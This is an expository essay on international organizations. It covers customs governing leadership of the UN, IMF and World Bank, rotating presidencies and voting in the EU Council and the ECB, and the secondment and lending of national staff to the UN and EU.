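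Waltz has mentioned "some type of caretaker". ABC News reported that some diplomats think one of the current Under-Secretaries-General could fill in. Several Under-Secretaries-General head departments reserved for permanent members, so a caretaker could in principle come from one of those five countries. That seems unlikely, because the other four would have good reason to object.

Five new elected members join the Council on 1 January, which would change some of the voters. The permanent members keep their seats, so they can wait. The Lowy Institute argues that some of them may even prefer a vacancy, since a caretaker would have less authority to speak about Ukraine, Gaza or Iran.

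### An American at the Bank, a European at the Fund

Forty-four governments designed the World Bank and the IMF at Bretton Woods in 1944. The founding treaties give a board of directors, who represent the member states, the power to choose each head. They don't mention the head's nationality. For other staff, they rank competence first and wide geographical recruitment second, much as the UN Charter does.

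The division of the two posts dates from 1946. The Bank needed to borrow from private investors, most of them American, so US officials wanted an American president whom Wall Street would trust. They thought Americans could not reasonably run both institutions, which counted against the obvious candidate to lead the IMF, Harry Dexter White of the US Treasury, who had drafted much of its design. White was also under suspicion of passing information to the Soviet Union. Eugene Meyer, an American financier, became the Bank's first president, and Camille Gutt, a former Belgian finance minister, became the IMF's first managing director.

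Every president of the Bank since then has been an American citizen, except for Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's Bulgarian chief executive, who filled in for a few weeks in 2019. All twelve managing directors of the IMF have been European. Five were French, and they held the post for more than half of the IMF's history. France therefore benefits from the custom of choosing a European to lead the IMF, while observing a custom at the UN that keeps its nationals out of the top post.

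Other countries have challenged both customs without success. In 2011 Agustín Carstens, the governor of Mexico's central bank, lost the IMF post to Christine Lagarde of France. The following year Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, Nigeria's finance minister and a former managing director at the World Bank, ran for its presidency against the American nominee, Jim Yong Kim, a doctor with a background in public health. Many development economists thought her better qualified, but the board chose Kim. Most later selections have had only one nominee.

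Voting shares help explain why the United States and Europe have kept these posts. Members of both institutions have votes roughly in proportion to their financial stakes. At the IMF, the United States has about 16.5 per cent of the votes and the members of the European Union together have about a quarter. With Japan, Britain and Canada, they have more than half, which is enough to elect a managing director. Shares at the Bank are similar. Each side can help the other keep its post, and a European government that voted against an American at the Bank would risk losing American support at the IMF.

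The United States has no formal veto over the choice of the IMF's managing director, but it has sometimes acted as if it had one. In 2000 it rejected Germany's first nominee, Caio Koch-Weser, and the job went to another German, Horst Köhler. As with Latin America's claim in 2026, custom determined which region the candidate would come from, but a dominant state still had a say in who was chosen.

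Georgieva, the IMF's current managing director, was one of the East Europeans who lost to Guterres in 2016. She had entered that race late and did badly in her only straw poll. In 2019 the IMF's governors removed an age limit so that she could become managing director, a post that customarily goes to a European. In September 2026 the IMF (2026) announced that she intended to appoint Isabel Schnabel, a German from the European Central Bank, to head its capital markets department. Ajay Banga, an American born in India, began a five-year term as president of the World Bank in June 2023.

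An American holds the IMF's second-ranking post, also by custom. Dan Katz, previously chief of staff at the US Treasury, became first deputy managing director in October 2025. Japan has supplied another deputy since 1997, and China has supplied one since 2011. The World Bank has several managing directors below its president, but no country has a similarly settled claim to any of these jobs.

### What a state keeps without the top post

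The United States is in much the same position at the IMF as the permanent members are at the UN. It is the most powerful member, custom keeps its nationals out of the top post, and it has other ways to protect its interests.

| | Permanent members at the UN | United States at the IMF | United States at the World Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a national in the top post | Never | Never | By custom, always |
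| Formal power over the choice | A veto each | About 16.5% of votes | About 16% of votes |
| Can block changes to the founding treaty | Yes, each of them | Yes | Yes |
| Posts just below the top | Several departments | First deputy managing director | None by settled custom |

Amending the treaties of the IMF and the World Bank requires 85 per cent of the votes. The United States is the only member with more than 15 per cent, so it is the only one that can block an amendment by itself. The IMF also requires 85 per cent to change members' shares, so other countries cannot reduce the American share without American consent.

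A dominant state gives up some influence when it leaves the top post to others, but probably more at the IMF than at the UN. The IMF's managing director chairs the board and oversees the staff who negotiate loans, so the board mostly votes on terms the staff have already worked out. The UN Secretary-General has no comparable sums to lend and depends more on persuasion. The managing director's influence over lending may be one reason the United States has wanted an American as deputy, who sees the loans before they reach the board.

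American control over who leads the World Bank is in one way weaker than the permanent members' control over who leads the UN. Countries with a majority of the Bank's votes could elect a Brazilian or a Nigerian as president at the next vacancy without changing any rule. Britain and Russia lost their customary seats on the International Court of Justice this way, when enough other states stopped voting for their candidates. A majority at the UN cannot remove the veto over the choice of Secretary-General, because amending the Charter requires the consent of all five permanent members.

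## Rotating presidencies and rotating votes in the European Union

In the European Union (EU), rotation is a written rule with a published timetable, unlike the regional rotation of the UN Secretary-General, which is a custom that states with a veto can ignore. Each member government takes a turn chairing the Council of the EU, and the governors of national central banks take turns voting on interest rates.

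### Six months in the chair

Ministers from the 27 member states negotiate and pass EU laws in the Council of the EU, usually together with the elected European Parliament. Governments take turns holding the Council's presidency for six months each, and the ministers and officials of the government in office chair almost all the meetings. In *The Presidency of the Council of the European Union*, Häge (2019) traces this arrangement to the 1952 treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community, the EU's forerunner, under which the chair passed between governments regardless of their size.

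When there were six members, a state's turn in the Council presidency came every three years. With 27, it comes every thirteen and a half. Germany, for example, held the presidency in 2007 and next in 2020. Högenauer and Mišík, in *Small States in EU Policy-Making* (2024), count five large member states, which have over 60 per cent of the EU's population. These states get 5 of every 27 turns, so they hold the presidency 19 per cent of the time.

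Since 2007, states have also worked in groups of three that share an 18-month programme. Ireland, which holds the presidency in the second half of 2026, is grouped with Lithuania and Greece, which follow in 2027. These programmes don't constrain the presidency much. *Entrepreneurs of Compromise* (Vaznonytė, 2022) describes them as broad, because each state adds its own priorities, and often outdated by the end of the 18 months.

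One of the chair's two main kinds of power is over the timetable. Most of the detailed work on EU laws happens in working parties of national officials, who need meeting rooms and interpreters, both of which are always in short supply. An official from the presidency country allocates them and can settle competing requests according to that government's priorities.

The chair also has power over the text. It keeps the single draft that everyone negotiates from and proposes compromises. It meets governments one by one in sessions known as "confessionals", where they reveal how much they are willing to concede. It also decides when to call a vote or declare a consensus. When the Council negotiates with the Parliament and the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, the chair speaks for all 27 governments and can be selective in what it reports back to them. About 75 per cent of legislation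 went through these three-way talks in 2016, up from less than 10 per cent in 2005.

Most of this rests on custom. Any member state can ask for an item to go on the agenda, and a simple majority can overrule the chair on procedure. Under the Council's handbook, the chair should be neutral on the content of laws but is expected to favour its own priorities in the timetable. Other governments can tolerate that because a chair that neglects a subject can delay it for six months at most, while a biased compromise text could permanently disadvantage them.

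### What the Lisbon Treaty took away

Until 2009, the rotating presidency also covered the European Council, where national leaders meet, and the meetings of foreign ministers. The Lisbon Treaty gave the European Council its own president, who has a term of two and a half years and can serve a second. It also gave the foreign ministers a permanent chair, the High Representative, who took over much of the work of representing the EU abroad. The finance ministers of the euro countries already had a separate chair, and the treaty recognized that position.

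Häge attributes the change to rotation becoming less practical as the EU grew, especially for subjects that need steady attention over several years. That is plausible, but the change probably hurt small states more than large ones. A German chancellor has a great deal of influence at a summit whoever chairs it, while a Maltese prime minister has much less and can no longer chair one.

### Does the chair change what the Council discusses?

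Individual cases suggest that governments can use the presidency to advance their own aims. In his 2006 book *Leadership and Negotiation in the European Union*, the political scientist Jonas Tallberg describes how Finland used its 1999 presidency to establish an EU policy towards the Union's northern neighbours by putting the subject on the agendas of several groups of ministers. Earlier that year, Germany used its own presidency to postpone the adoption of an informally agreed law on scrapped cars while it gathered enough votes to block it.

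These were unusual disputes, so Häge (2017), in *The scheduling power of the EU Council Presidency*, looked for the same effect in routine work, using Council records of working party meetings from 1995 to 2014. The records covered 40 presidencies and 17 policy areas. Häge calculated each area's monthly share of total meeting time, removed long-term trends and seasonal patterns, and estimated how much of the remaining variation followed the change of presidency.

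The share was more than 10 per cent in 14 of the 17 areas. It was highest for research, at 37 per cent, and about 29 per cent for telecommunications and development aid. It was zero for the environment, perhaps because a single working party handles nearly all environmental law and meets every week regardless.

If the chair had no control over the timetable, the figures should have been close to zero everywhere. But the study did not measure what each government wanted to discuss, so it cannot show that the extra meetings went to the chair's own priorities. Work on a subject also tends to come in bursts of several months, which could produce some of this pattern.

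An earlier study by Andreas Warntjen, covering 1984 to 2003, partly fills the gap. It used party manifestos to judge how much each government cared about the environment. Governments that cared more got a larger share of pending environmental laws adopted during their presidencies. This may be consistent with Häge's finding of no effect, since a chair can get more laws out of the same weekly meeting by choosing what to discuss.

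### Does the chair get better results?

It is harder to show that the chair changes the content of laws. The main evidence comes from a project that interviewed experts about 66 legislative proposals from around 1999 and 2000, when the EU had 15 members. For each disputed issue, the researchers placed every government's position and the final outcome on a scale from 0 to 100.

Thomson, in *The council presidency in the European Union* (2008), found that outcomes were closer to the position of the state that held the presidency when the law was adopted. Schalk, Torenvlied, Weesie and colleagues (2007) also found an advantage for the presidency, but only in the final stage of negotiations.

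Warntjen (2008), in *The Council Presidency*, pointed out a problem with comparing distances across issues. One issue's scale ran from no funding to €2.5 billion and another's ran between two wordings of a phrase about education, yet both distances counted as 100 points. Warntjen therefore asked only whether the outcome was closer to a state's position than a model of the negotiation predicted. If the model predicts 40, a state wants 80 and the outcome is 55, that state has done better than expected.

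The study used two models. In the compromise model, the predicted outcome is a weighted average of all the governments' positions:

outcome = Σ(importance × voting power × position) ÷ Σ(importance × voting power)

"Importance" is how much a government cares about the issue. The other model assumes hard bargaining, in which the outcome moves only as far as the least enthusiastic government whose vote is needed will accept. The table shows the estimated chance that a state does better than predicted.

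| Model | Commission on its side? | Not in the chair | In the chair at adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard bargaining | No | 14.5% | 30.8% |
| Hard bargaining | Yes | 32.4% | 55.7% |
| Compromise | No | 28.2% | 43.7% |
| Compromise | Yes | 49.9% | 66.3% |

Holding the presidency when a law was adopted helped a government about as much as having the Commission's support. The effect looks large, but it rests on limited data. The analysis had 1,381 observations, one for each government's position on each of 94 issues. Only one government can hold the presidency when a law is adopted, so at most 94 of the observations are of a government in that position.

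Selection is also a serious problem. A government that finishes the laws that have turned out well for it and leaves the rest to its successors will look successful in the data, even if it changed nothing in any law. The political scientist Mareike Kleine argues that chairs behave this way. Britain, for instance, strongly objected to a proposed law on working hours and let it stall during its presidency in 1992. Warntjen also found no advantage for states holding the presidency when ministers reached political agreement at first reading, although the chair controls the text at that stage too. One explanation Warntjen offers is that chairs influence the timing of decisions more than their content.

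The EU budget allows a better test. The Council works on it in the second half of each year, and governments settle the order of presidencies long in advance, so a country can't time its presidency to coincide with the budget. Carnegie and Marinov (2017), in *Foreign Aid, Human Rights, and Democracy Promotion*, found that countries received considerably more EU aid when their former colonial ruler held the presidency during budget-making. Deniz Aksoy found that member states also got a larger share of EU money when they held the presidency during budget negotiations.

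Iannantuoni (2021) broke down the aid figures in *Strategy and Volatility in Foreign Aid Allocation* and found a less regular pattern. Some former colonial powers did not steer more money to their former colonies, and some former colonies gained nothing. But EU aid did shift towards the countries that the chair favoured in its own aid programme. The chair therefore seems to have some influence over EU aid, although colonial ties do not reliably predict where the money goes.

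It remains unclear why the other governments accept this, since they could easily outvote the chair. Häge suggests that the chair's gains may be too small to be worth opposing, or too well hidden for others to notice.

### Small states and large ones

Tallberg's clearest examples of chairs shaping an outcome involve large states. As chair in 1999, Germany got a farm policy reform that closely followed its own position paper, and France used its 2000 presidency to push its own views in the Treaty of Nice negotiations. In such cases it is hard to separate the chair's power from the country's. Häge suspects that large states are more willing to break the neutrality rule and less likely to be challenged when they do. However, during its 2007 presidency Germany gave up its relatively friendly line on Russia to get a common position that eastern members could accept.

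Schalk and colleagues tested whether the advantage of holding the presidency depended on a state's voting power and found that it did not. This suggests that small states gain about as much as large ones, although the data cover too few presidencies to rule out a moderate difference.

If small and large states gain equally from holding the presidency, rotation helps small states relative to large ones, but not by much. In Warntjen's hard-bargaining model, holding the presidency raises the chance of success by 16.3 percentage points for a state without the Commission's support. Each state holds it for one half-year in 27, so the average gain over a full cycle is 0.6 points. The gain could be smaller, because Häge reports that the presidency's influence may have weakened after ten countries joined in 2004.

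Large states may not dominate everyday EU law-making. Arregui and Thomson, in *States' bargaining success in the European Union* (2009), found no clear winners among the member states. *How the European Union does not work* found that small states did disproportionately well on ordinary legislation, while Germany and especially France did badly. The presidency can't explain much of that because each state holds it so rarely. Both results depend on which proposals reach the Council, and a large state may have used its influence before then.

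### Rotating votes at the European Central Bank

The European Central Bank (ECB) sets interest rates for the 21 countries that use the euro. Its Governing Council has 27 members: the governors of the 21 national central banks and the six members of the Executive Board, who run the bank. Until the end of 2014, all members had a vote. The EU treaties required votes to rotate once there were more than 18 governors, and Lithuania became the nineteenth euro country in January 2015. According to the ECB's *Rotation of voting rights in the Governing Council* (2014), the rotation is meant to keep the Council able to act as it grows.

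The governors of the five countries with the largest economies and financial sectors (Germany, France, Italy, Spain and the Netherlands) share four votes, and the other sixteen governors share eleven. The votes rotate monthly within each group, so a governor from the top five votes 80 per cent of the time (4 ÷ 5) and any other governor 69 per cent (11 ÷ 16). The six board members always vote.

| Group | Members | Votes each month | Average months with a vote per year | Share of votes | Share if all 27 voted |
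|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governors, five largest countries | 5 | 4 | 9.6 | 19.0% | 18.5% |
| Other governors | 16 | 11 | 8.25 | 52.4% | 59.3% |
| Executive Board | 6 | 6 | 12 | 28.6% | 22.2% |

The two right-hand columns show that the rotation gives the largest countries' governors a slightly larger share of the votes than they would have if everyone voted. The smaller countries' governors have lost about seven percentage points, almost all of it to the board. Board members are not supposed to represent their countries, but French, German and Italian nationals have sat on the board for nearly all of the bank's history.

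New members also reduce how often governors vote only in the smaller countries. When Bulgaria adopted the euro in January 2026, the other governors outside the top five went from voting 73 per cent of the time to 69 per cent, while the top five stayed at 80 per cent. In a single year, though, a governor outside the top five can vote more often than one in it. In the ECB's calendar for 2025, Slovakia's governor has a vote in ten months and France's in nine.

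Each month six governors have no vote, one from the top five and five from the rest, but they still attend, receive all the papers and speak. This matters mainly because the Governing Council usually decides by consensus. *A new member at the table* (Baez Seara and Deyanova, 2026) notes that the chance to argue a case may be as important as the right to vote. Attending also keeps governors informed for later votes, since a governor without a vote in March may have one in April, when the same question comes back. But the discussion still has 27 participants, so the rotation does little to make meetings more manageable.

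The rotation also doesn't apply to decisions about the ECB's own finances, such as its capital and the distribution of its profits and losses. Governors vote on these matters in proportion to the capital their central banks have paid in, and the board has no votes. Each central bank's share depends on its country's population and economic output, so Germany has far more say than Malta.

The US Federal Reserve has a harsher voting rotation. Its rate-setting committee has twelve votes. The board in Washington and the New York Reserve Bank permanently hold seven and one of these, respectively. The heads of the Chicago and Cleveland banks vote every other year, and the other nine vote one year in three.

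### A month in charge of the Security Council

The UN Security Council's monthly presidency passes between the members in English alphabetical order, so Latvia's turn in November 2026 came just before Liberia's.

The rotation treats all states on the Council at any one time equally. But a permanent member presides about once every 15 months indefinitely, while an elected member gets one or two turns before its term ends. If the elected seats rotated evenly, each of the 188 other states would preside once or twice in 38 years, compared with about 30 times for each permanent member.

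The president of the UN Security Council calls meetings, approves the draft agenda and can hold a debate on a subject of its choice. Other members can also ask for meetings. Nine votes settle a dispute over the agenda, and no member can veto that decision. The presidency's rotation does not change which members can veto resolutions. The president has less control over texts than the chair of the EU Council. By custom, Britain, France and the United States write the first drafts of most resolutions on particular countries, whoever is presiding.

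Evidence that the presidency matters comes mainly from single episodes, and none of it seems as systematic as Häge's count of meeting time. The best example is Olara Otunnu's role in ending the deadlock over the Secretary-General in 1981. Latvia could not repeat that success in November 2026. A skilful president can help the permanent members find a candidate they all accept, but can't force them to agree.

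### What makes a turn worth having

A rotating post's influence seems to depend mostly on its powers. The EU chair gets some results because it controls a draft that other governments need, while the Security Council's president has no comparable power. The ECB rotates voting rights, which matter little because its Governing Council seldom votes.

Staff and experience affect how much a government can do with those powers. Vaznonytė compares Latvia and Luxembourg, two small states that held consecutive presidencies during the 2015 migration crisis. Latvia, in its first presidency, tripled the staff working on migration at its mission in Brussels but still had fewer than Luxembourg. It mostly did preparatory work for national leaders and the Commission. Luxembourg, in its twelfth presidency, organized extra informal meetings and called a vote on a plan to relocate migrants, which passed despite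 opposition from Hungary, Slovakia, Romania and the Czech Republic.

Luxembourg also had six more months to see the crisis coming, so experience may not explain the whole difference. Croatia was new to the presidency when the COVID-19 pandemic began in 2020, and it quickly activated the EU's crisis procedures and called ministers together. Like every presidency, it had help from the Council's permanent secretariat. A government with few officials has to rely more on the secretariat, so some of the presidency's influence may pass to permanent staff.

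Short terms limit both the good and the harm a chair can do. Governments that dislike a chair's proposal can wait for the next one, and many laws take longer to negotiate than the six-month term. In 1975 the Belgian prime minister, Leo Tindemans, recommended extending the presidency to a year. The EU's forerunner then had nine members, so each would have waited nine years between terms. With 27 members the wait would be 27 years, and a state that missed its chance to influence a major reform would probably not chair again until long after the reform was settled.

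## Secondment: staff lent by governments

Staff can rotate, as presidencies do, when governments second employees to an organization for a few years and then replace them. Seconded employees work for the organization but expect to return to careers that their home government controls.

### Who pays, who recalls and who promotes

The UN Administrative Tribunal defined secondment in 1964 and repeated the definition in *Judgement No. 482* of 1990. Under this definition, a seconded official works away from the home employer but keeps the right to return and any rights to promotion and a pension. Without these rights, few diplomats or army officers would risk several years abroad. But the same rights give the home government ways to reward or punish the official.

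A government may be able to stop a seconded official's salary, recall the official or refuse to extend the loan, even if the organization likes their work. Promotion at home may matter most, because it affects officials whom nobody ever threatens. Someone who spends three years in New York at the age of 35 may have another 25 in the ministry, and can guess what the ministry would like. Article 100 of the UN Charter forbids staff to take instructions from governments, but an official can act on such a guess without being instructed.

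These powers vary with the type of loan.

| Arrangement | Who pays the salary | Must the person refuse government instructions? | What usually follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconded UN staff member | UN | Yes, under Article 100 | Return to the government |
| Personnel lent free of charge | Government | Not under Article 100, though many sign a similar promise | Return to the government |
| Junior Professional Officer | UN, with the donor government's money | Yes, under Article 100 | Search for another job |
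| National diplomat in the EU's diplomatic service | EU | Yes, under EU rules | Return to the foreign ministry |

### The Soviet system at the UN

For most of the Cold War, the Soviet Union lent its nationals to the UN on fixed-term contracts and did not let them make careers there. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Soviet Presence in the U.N. Secretariat* (1985), which US intelligence agencies prepared, describes this practice in detail. The report is one government's case against a rival and gives few sources.

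The report counted 773 Soviet nationals in the UN system in 1984, including 469 in the UN itself and 69 in the International Atomic Energy Agency. According to the report, none of them applied directly. The Foreign Ministry proposed candidates, the KGB (the Soviet security service) checked them, and the Communist Party's Central Committee approved them. Ministries came to regard particular UN jobs as their property.

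Once in New York or Geneva, the official supposedly also answered to the Soviet mission, the country's delegation to the UN. The mission gave instructions, reviewed the official's UN work and wrote the evaluation for Moscow. Officials also had to hand their whole UN salary to a finance clerk, who paid them what a diplomat of the same rank earned, plus 10 per cent. The report estimated that the Soviet government gained about $20 million a year this way, or roughly $26,000 per official. Other countries' contributions covered 90 per cent of the salaries.

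If this is accurate, the Soviet government had all three kinds of control, including over pay, even though the UN formally paid the salaries. The claim about salaries is fairly believable, because Chinese staff later made the same complaint about their own government. The report has weaker evidence about what the Soviet Union gained in UN decisions. It describes a Soviet Under-Secretary-General passing five pencilled notes to the Soviet delegate during a debate on the Congo in 1962, which is good evidence of divided loyalty but doesn't show that the notes affected any decision.

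The report also alleges that the Soviet Union deliberately stayed below its desirable range, the UN's target for the number of Soviet staff, so that it could press for the particular posts it wanted. A rival could describe almost any staffing level as a tactic, but this one would work, because a state with a shortfall can use it to argue for its candidate whenever an important job opens.

The United States responded by using its power as host. In 1985 it restricted about 500 UN employees from the Soviet Union and five other countries to within 25 miles of headquarters unless they followed its travel controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Ordering Drastic Cuts in Soviet U.N. Staff*. It then capped the size of the Soviet mission.

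### Yakimetz: can a government block a career?

Vladimir Yakimetz, a Soviet translator, joined the UN in 1977 on a five-year contract and later moved to a planning office. The letter extending his contract to December 1983 described him as on secondment from the Soviet government. According to the United Nations (1987) summary of his case, his superior told him on 8 February 1983 of plans to request another extension. Yakimetz applied for asylum in the United States on 9 February and resigned from Soviet government service on 10 February. In November the UN told him it would not extend his contract again.

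The General Assembly had decided in 1982 that staff with five years of good service should get "every reasonable consideration" for a career appointment. Yakimetz argued that the UN could not have considered him properly if it believed it needed Soviet permission. He had some evidence of this belief, because the Secretary-General's executive assistant had told the *New York Times* that Soviet consent was essential to extending the contract, and that "the Soviets refused".

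The UN Administrative Tribunal, which then heard staff disputes, ruled against him in 1984. It held that extending a secondment requires the government's consent, because the government is lending the employee, but that a career appointment is a new contract, which the Secretary-General could have offered without asking Moscow. He didn't have to offer one, though, and the Tribunal accepted his word that he had given the request reasonable consideration.

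The International Court of Justice reviewed the judgment in an advisory opinion on 27 May 1987. It could not retry the case, and considered only whether the Tribunal had left a question undecided or misread the Charter. The judges answered no to both, unanimously on the first and by 11 votes to 3 on the second. They acknowledged that the Tribunal had not asked the Secretary-General when or how he had considered Yakimetz. The Tribunal might also have read the officials' statements as evidence that the lack of Soviet consent had mattered more than the UN admitted. But the majority did not think either point meant that the Tribunal had misread the Charter.

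The three dissenters came from the United States, Britain and Norway. The majority included the Italian and Japanese judges as well as the Soviet and Chinese judges, so the vote did not simply follow Cold War alliances. In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Schwebel*, the American judge agreed with the answer to the first question but did not think the Tribunal's judgment was sound.

Formally, a government could veto the extension of a secondment but not a career appointment. This distinction did little to help Yakimetz, because a Secretary-General who wanted to please a government could also refuse the career appointment and say he had considered it carefully.

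### Qiu, Zhou and Yao: when is a loan really a loan?

Three years later the same Tribunal examined the Secretary-General's reasons much more closely. Rong Qiu, Kefu Zhou and Jiping Yao had trained at a UN-supported language course in Beijing, and in 1984 they became verbatim reporters, who write down speeches word for word. Their five-year contracts stated that they were "on secondment from the Government of China". They were rated very good or better, and in the spring of 1989 their department recommended them for appointments that would lead to permanent careers.

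The UN instead asked China to extend the secondments by two years. China agreed to a few months, until 31 December, and said it would recommend successors. By then the three had opposed the Chinese government's treatment of the student demonstrators in Beijing. They also said they had refused to hand over their salaries, and that China had let three colleagues stay on who had joined at the same time.

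The Secretary-General turned down their requests for career appointments, arguing that China's delegates had to trust the people recording their speeches and that political hostility among colleagues could disrupt the work. He also argued that permanent appointments would interfere with the rotation of Chinese staff, on which the training course in Beijing depended.

The UN Administrative Tribunal rejected all of this on 25 May 1990. Nobody had complained about the three reporters' work or conduct, so the UN was punishing them for things they might do. The Tribunal also found no evidence that China would have closed the course.

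More importantly, the Tribunal found that the three had never been on secondment. No document set out the terms of a loan or named a job to which they could return. Zhou had gone to the training course straight from university and had never had a job. The Tribunal held that without a genuine secondment, the Secretary-General "cannot legally invoke a decision of a Government to justify his own action". It ordered career appointments for all three, or three years' salary each if the Secretary-General refused. *Qiu v. Secretary-General of the United Nations* (Knox, 1991) reports that the three got the appointments.

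The judgment could have affected many other staff. Knox, who worked at the US State Department, notes that the UN usually recorded a secondment with just a line in the letter of appointment, which the Tribunal had found inadequate. But a government could keep its hold on an official by documenting the secondment properly. The Tribunal said that a rotation system was lawful if it rested on genuine secondments and did not rule out career appointments. A government therefore has the strongest legal claim over the officials with the firmest promise of a job at home.

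The Tribunal did not decide whether the three could recover the salary they said they had given to the Chinese mission, because they had raised the matter too late. The Secretary-General was already looking into both deductions from UN salaries and "supplements", which some governments pay their nationals on top of UN pay. Supplements also make an official depend on the home government.

### Free officers for peacekeeping headquarters

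The UN paid Yakimetz and the three Chinese reporters. In the 1990s it also used many staff whom governments lent free of charge, called "gratis personnel". UN peacekeeping had grown quickly, and member states had approved missions without paying for enough headquarters staff to plan and supply them.

By October 1996 governments were lending the peacekeeping department 141 military officers, 17 of whom were in the field, according to a United Nations (1997) summary of the Secretary-General's report. Another 87 people worked for the war crimes tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda. About 80 per cent of all gratis personnel came from developed countries. Most remained employees of their governments, so they were not subject to Article 100 or accountable to the Secretary-General. The UN mostly accepted governments' nominees without checking their qualifications.

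The United Nations' *Gratis personnel provided by Governments and other entities* (1997) lists by nationality the 133 people on loan to the peacekeeping department in September 1997. The table sorts them into today's regional groups.

| Regional group | People on loan | Main lenders |
|---|---|---|
| Western European and others | 102 | United States 20, Italy 15, France 8, United Kingdom 7 |
| Latin American and Caribbean | 15 | Brazil 8, Argentina 6 |
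| Asia-Pacific | 6 | Singapore 3 |
| Eastern European | 6 | Russia 3, Czech Republic 3 |
| African | 4 | South Africa 2 |

The Western group supplied 77 per cent of the staff on loan. India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, which sent some of the largest contingents of troops in the mid-1990s, supplied none. Some of the staff on loan did important work, including the head of the service that planned new missions, 14 of that service's other staff, and nine duty officers in the centre that monitored events in the field. Another 15 processed financial claims, work that had little need for serving soldiers from rich countries.

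### The objections of 1997

The General Assembly's budget committee debated the practice in March 1997, and the United Nations' *Summary Record of the 50th Meeting* (1997) gives the arguments. Tanzania, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, said that the system favoured states rich enough to keep an officer in New York. Some staff on loan had moved into regular UN jobs, sometimes bypassing the usual recruitment. The UN was also accepting free staff while telling its own employees that they were redundant.

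Pakistan said that 125 of the peacekeeping department's 143 military personnel were on loan, so the UN had in effect subcontracted the department to a few members. It also cited the Secretary-General's report, which said that the UN had invited some of the lending governments to put forward candidates for vacant staff posts, and they had replied that they would rather lend people. A government that only wanted the UN to have good officers should have been happy for the UN to hire them. Cuba accused some states of using loans to infiltrate the Secretariat and obtain sensitive information.

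The United States replied that only serving officers had the necessary expertise, and that ordinary recruitment would have been too slow. It conceded that UN staff sometimes reported to people not bound by staff rules, but said better management could fix this. The European Union pointed out that the Assembly itself had invited governments to lend staff, and that prosecutors at the war crimes tribunals could not have achieved as much without the lent staff.

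Governments paid about $12.5 million a year in salaries for the 124 officers at peacekeeping headquarters, equal to only about 1 per cent of the projected peacekeeping budget for 1997. The UN had to provide desks, computers and support staff for them. Including set-up costs, it spent a third as much on the officers as their governments did. The UN could probably have afforded to hire its own officers if member states had agreed to pay for them.

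On 15 September 1997 the Assembly adopted resolution 51/243 without a vote, according to the United Nations record. The United Nations' *Phasing out the use of gratis personnel in the Secretariat* (1997) sets out its terms. The Secretary-General could no longer seek gratis personnel to save money, and had to phase out most of those already there. He could still accept them, but only to provide very specialized skills that the UN lacked, for a limited time, or to give urgent temporary help with a new task until the Assembly had decided on its funding.

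### What the ban changed

The total fell from 289 people at the end of September 1997 to 204 a month later, mostly because the UN had stopped counting about 80 disaster specialists who worked only when needed. The number in the peacekeeping department fell by just three, to 130.

The main reduction came afterwards. In April 1998 the head of the peacekeeping department announced a plan to stop using lent staff by the end of the year and open 106 posts to general recruitment (United Nations, 1998). The United States warned against moving too fast. The budget committee settled on February 1999 as the deadline for replacing the lent staff, according to the Group of 77's *G-77 seeks to phase out "gratis personnel" as soon as possible*.

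About 36 of the 106 posts still needed officers in active military or police service, according to a United Nations meeting record. These officers are UN staff on UN pay, and Article 100 applies to them, but they return to their own forces afterwards. This arrangement causes legal conflicts because UN staff may not accept pay or benefits from a government, while some countries' laws require serving officers to keep receiving them. The United Nations' *Seconded active-duty military and police personnel* (2020) addresses these conflicts. The Assembly has since extended exceptional measures until 1 July 2027 and invited the Secretary-General to consider more ways of keeping these officers impartial, according to a United Nations resolution.

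The ban also left out perhaps the most sensitive group, the staff whom governments lent to the commission that inspected Iraq's weapons. There were 109 of them in 1997. The commission, which the CIA had allegedly used as cover, was exempt because it had its own rules. When the Security Council replaced it in 1999, it required the new commission's staff to be UN employees bound by Article 100. Inspectors could then no longer be employed by an interested government, though governments could still share intelligence with them.

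Other UN bodies still use free staff. The UN's civil aviation agency, ICAO, reported having 70 gratis personnel alongside its 652 staff at the end of 2024.

### Two ways in for young professionals

Governments also pay for junior staff through the Junior Professional Officer (JPO) programme, which began in 1961. A government pays the UN to employ a young graduate, usually one of its own nationals, for two or three years. The UN classes these officers, whom it also calls associate experts, as a type of gratis personnel, but the 1997 ban did not affect them. Even the Group of 77 did not object to them. They sign UN contracts, and most have no government job waiting for them, so their governments have less hold over them than over a lent army officer.

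The UN's own entry route, the young professionals programme, selects people by examination and pays them from the UN's budget. The two schemes favour different countries.

| | Junior Professional Officers | Young professionals programme |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | A donor government | The UN |
| Who can apply | Mostly nationals of the donor | Mainly nationals of states below, or close to falling below, their desirable range |
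| Counts towards the desirable range | No | Yes, in a geographical post |
| After the first contract | No guaranteed job | Normally a lasting appointment, if performance is good |

Recruitment through the young professionals programme fell by more than half in 2024, when the UN was short of cash. But a donor can send more junior professional officers (JPOs) whenever it is willing to pay for them, even if, like Italy, it is already above its desirable range.

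Former Junior Professional Officers (JPOs) have an advantage when they later apply for regular posts, because they have several years of UN experience and a supervisor who can recommend them. Equally able graduates from countries that can't afford the programme have neither. Some donors reduce this problem by also paying for candidates from developing countries, but they still decide how many to fund and can stop at any time.

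### A third of the EU's diplomats

The 2010 decision that set up the European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service, requires at least a third of its administrators to be on loan from the diplomatic services of member states. Administrators do policy and diplomatic work and range from desk officers to ambassadors. At least 60 per cent of them must be permanent EU officials, so temporary national diplomats can make up between a third and 40 per cent.

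The EU's minimum is roughly the share of short-term officials that Hammarskjöld considered a safe maximum. The difference makes sense because the service depends on the cooperation of 27 foreign ministries, which have their own diplomats and might otherwise have ignored it.

EU rules give governments less control over the diplomats they lend than the Soviet Union had over its UN staff. The EU pays the diplomats, and they may not take instructions from home. They can stay for up to eight years, or ten in exceptional cases. Their governments must guarantee them a job when they return, although a diplomat who has annoyed the ministry may still end up in a dull department.

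The rule reserves posts for national diplomats as a group, without giving each country a share. The decision calls only for a "meaningful presence" of nationals from every member state, so a large foreign ministry with many strong candidates could win a disproportionate number of posts.

### Where seconded officials' loyalties lie

The best evidence on loyalty comes from the European Commission, which borrows several hundred "national experts" at a time. Their home employers keep paying their salaries, which could lead them to act for their governments. For *The Compound Machinery of Government* (2008), Jarle Trondal, Caspar van den Berg and Semin Suvarierol surveyed and interviewed current and former experts. Most said they were guided mainly by their Commission department, their professional expertise and the interests of the EU as a whole, and much less by their home governments.

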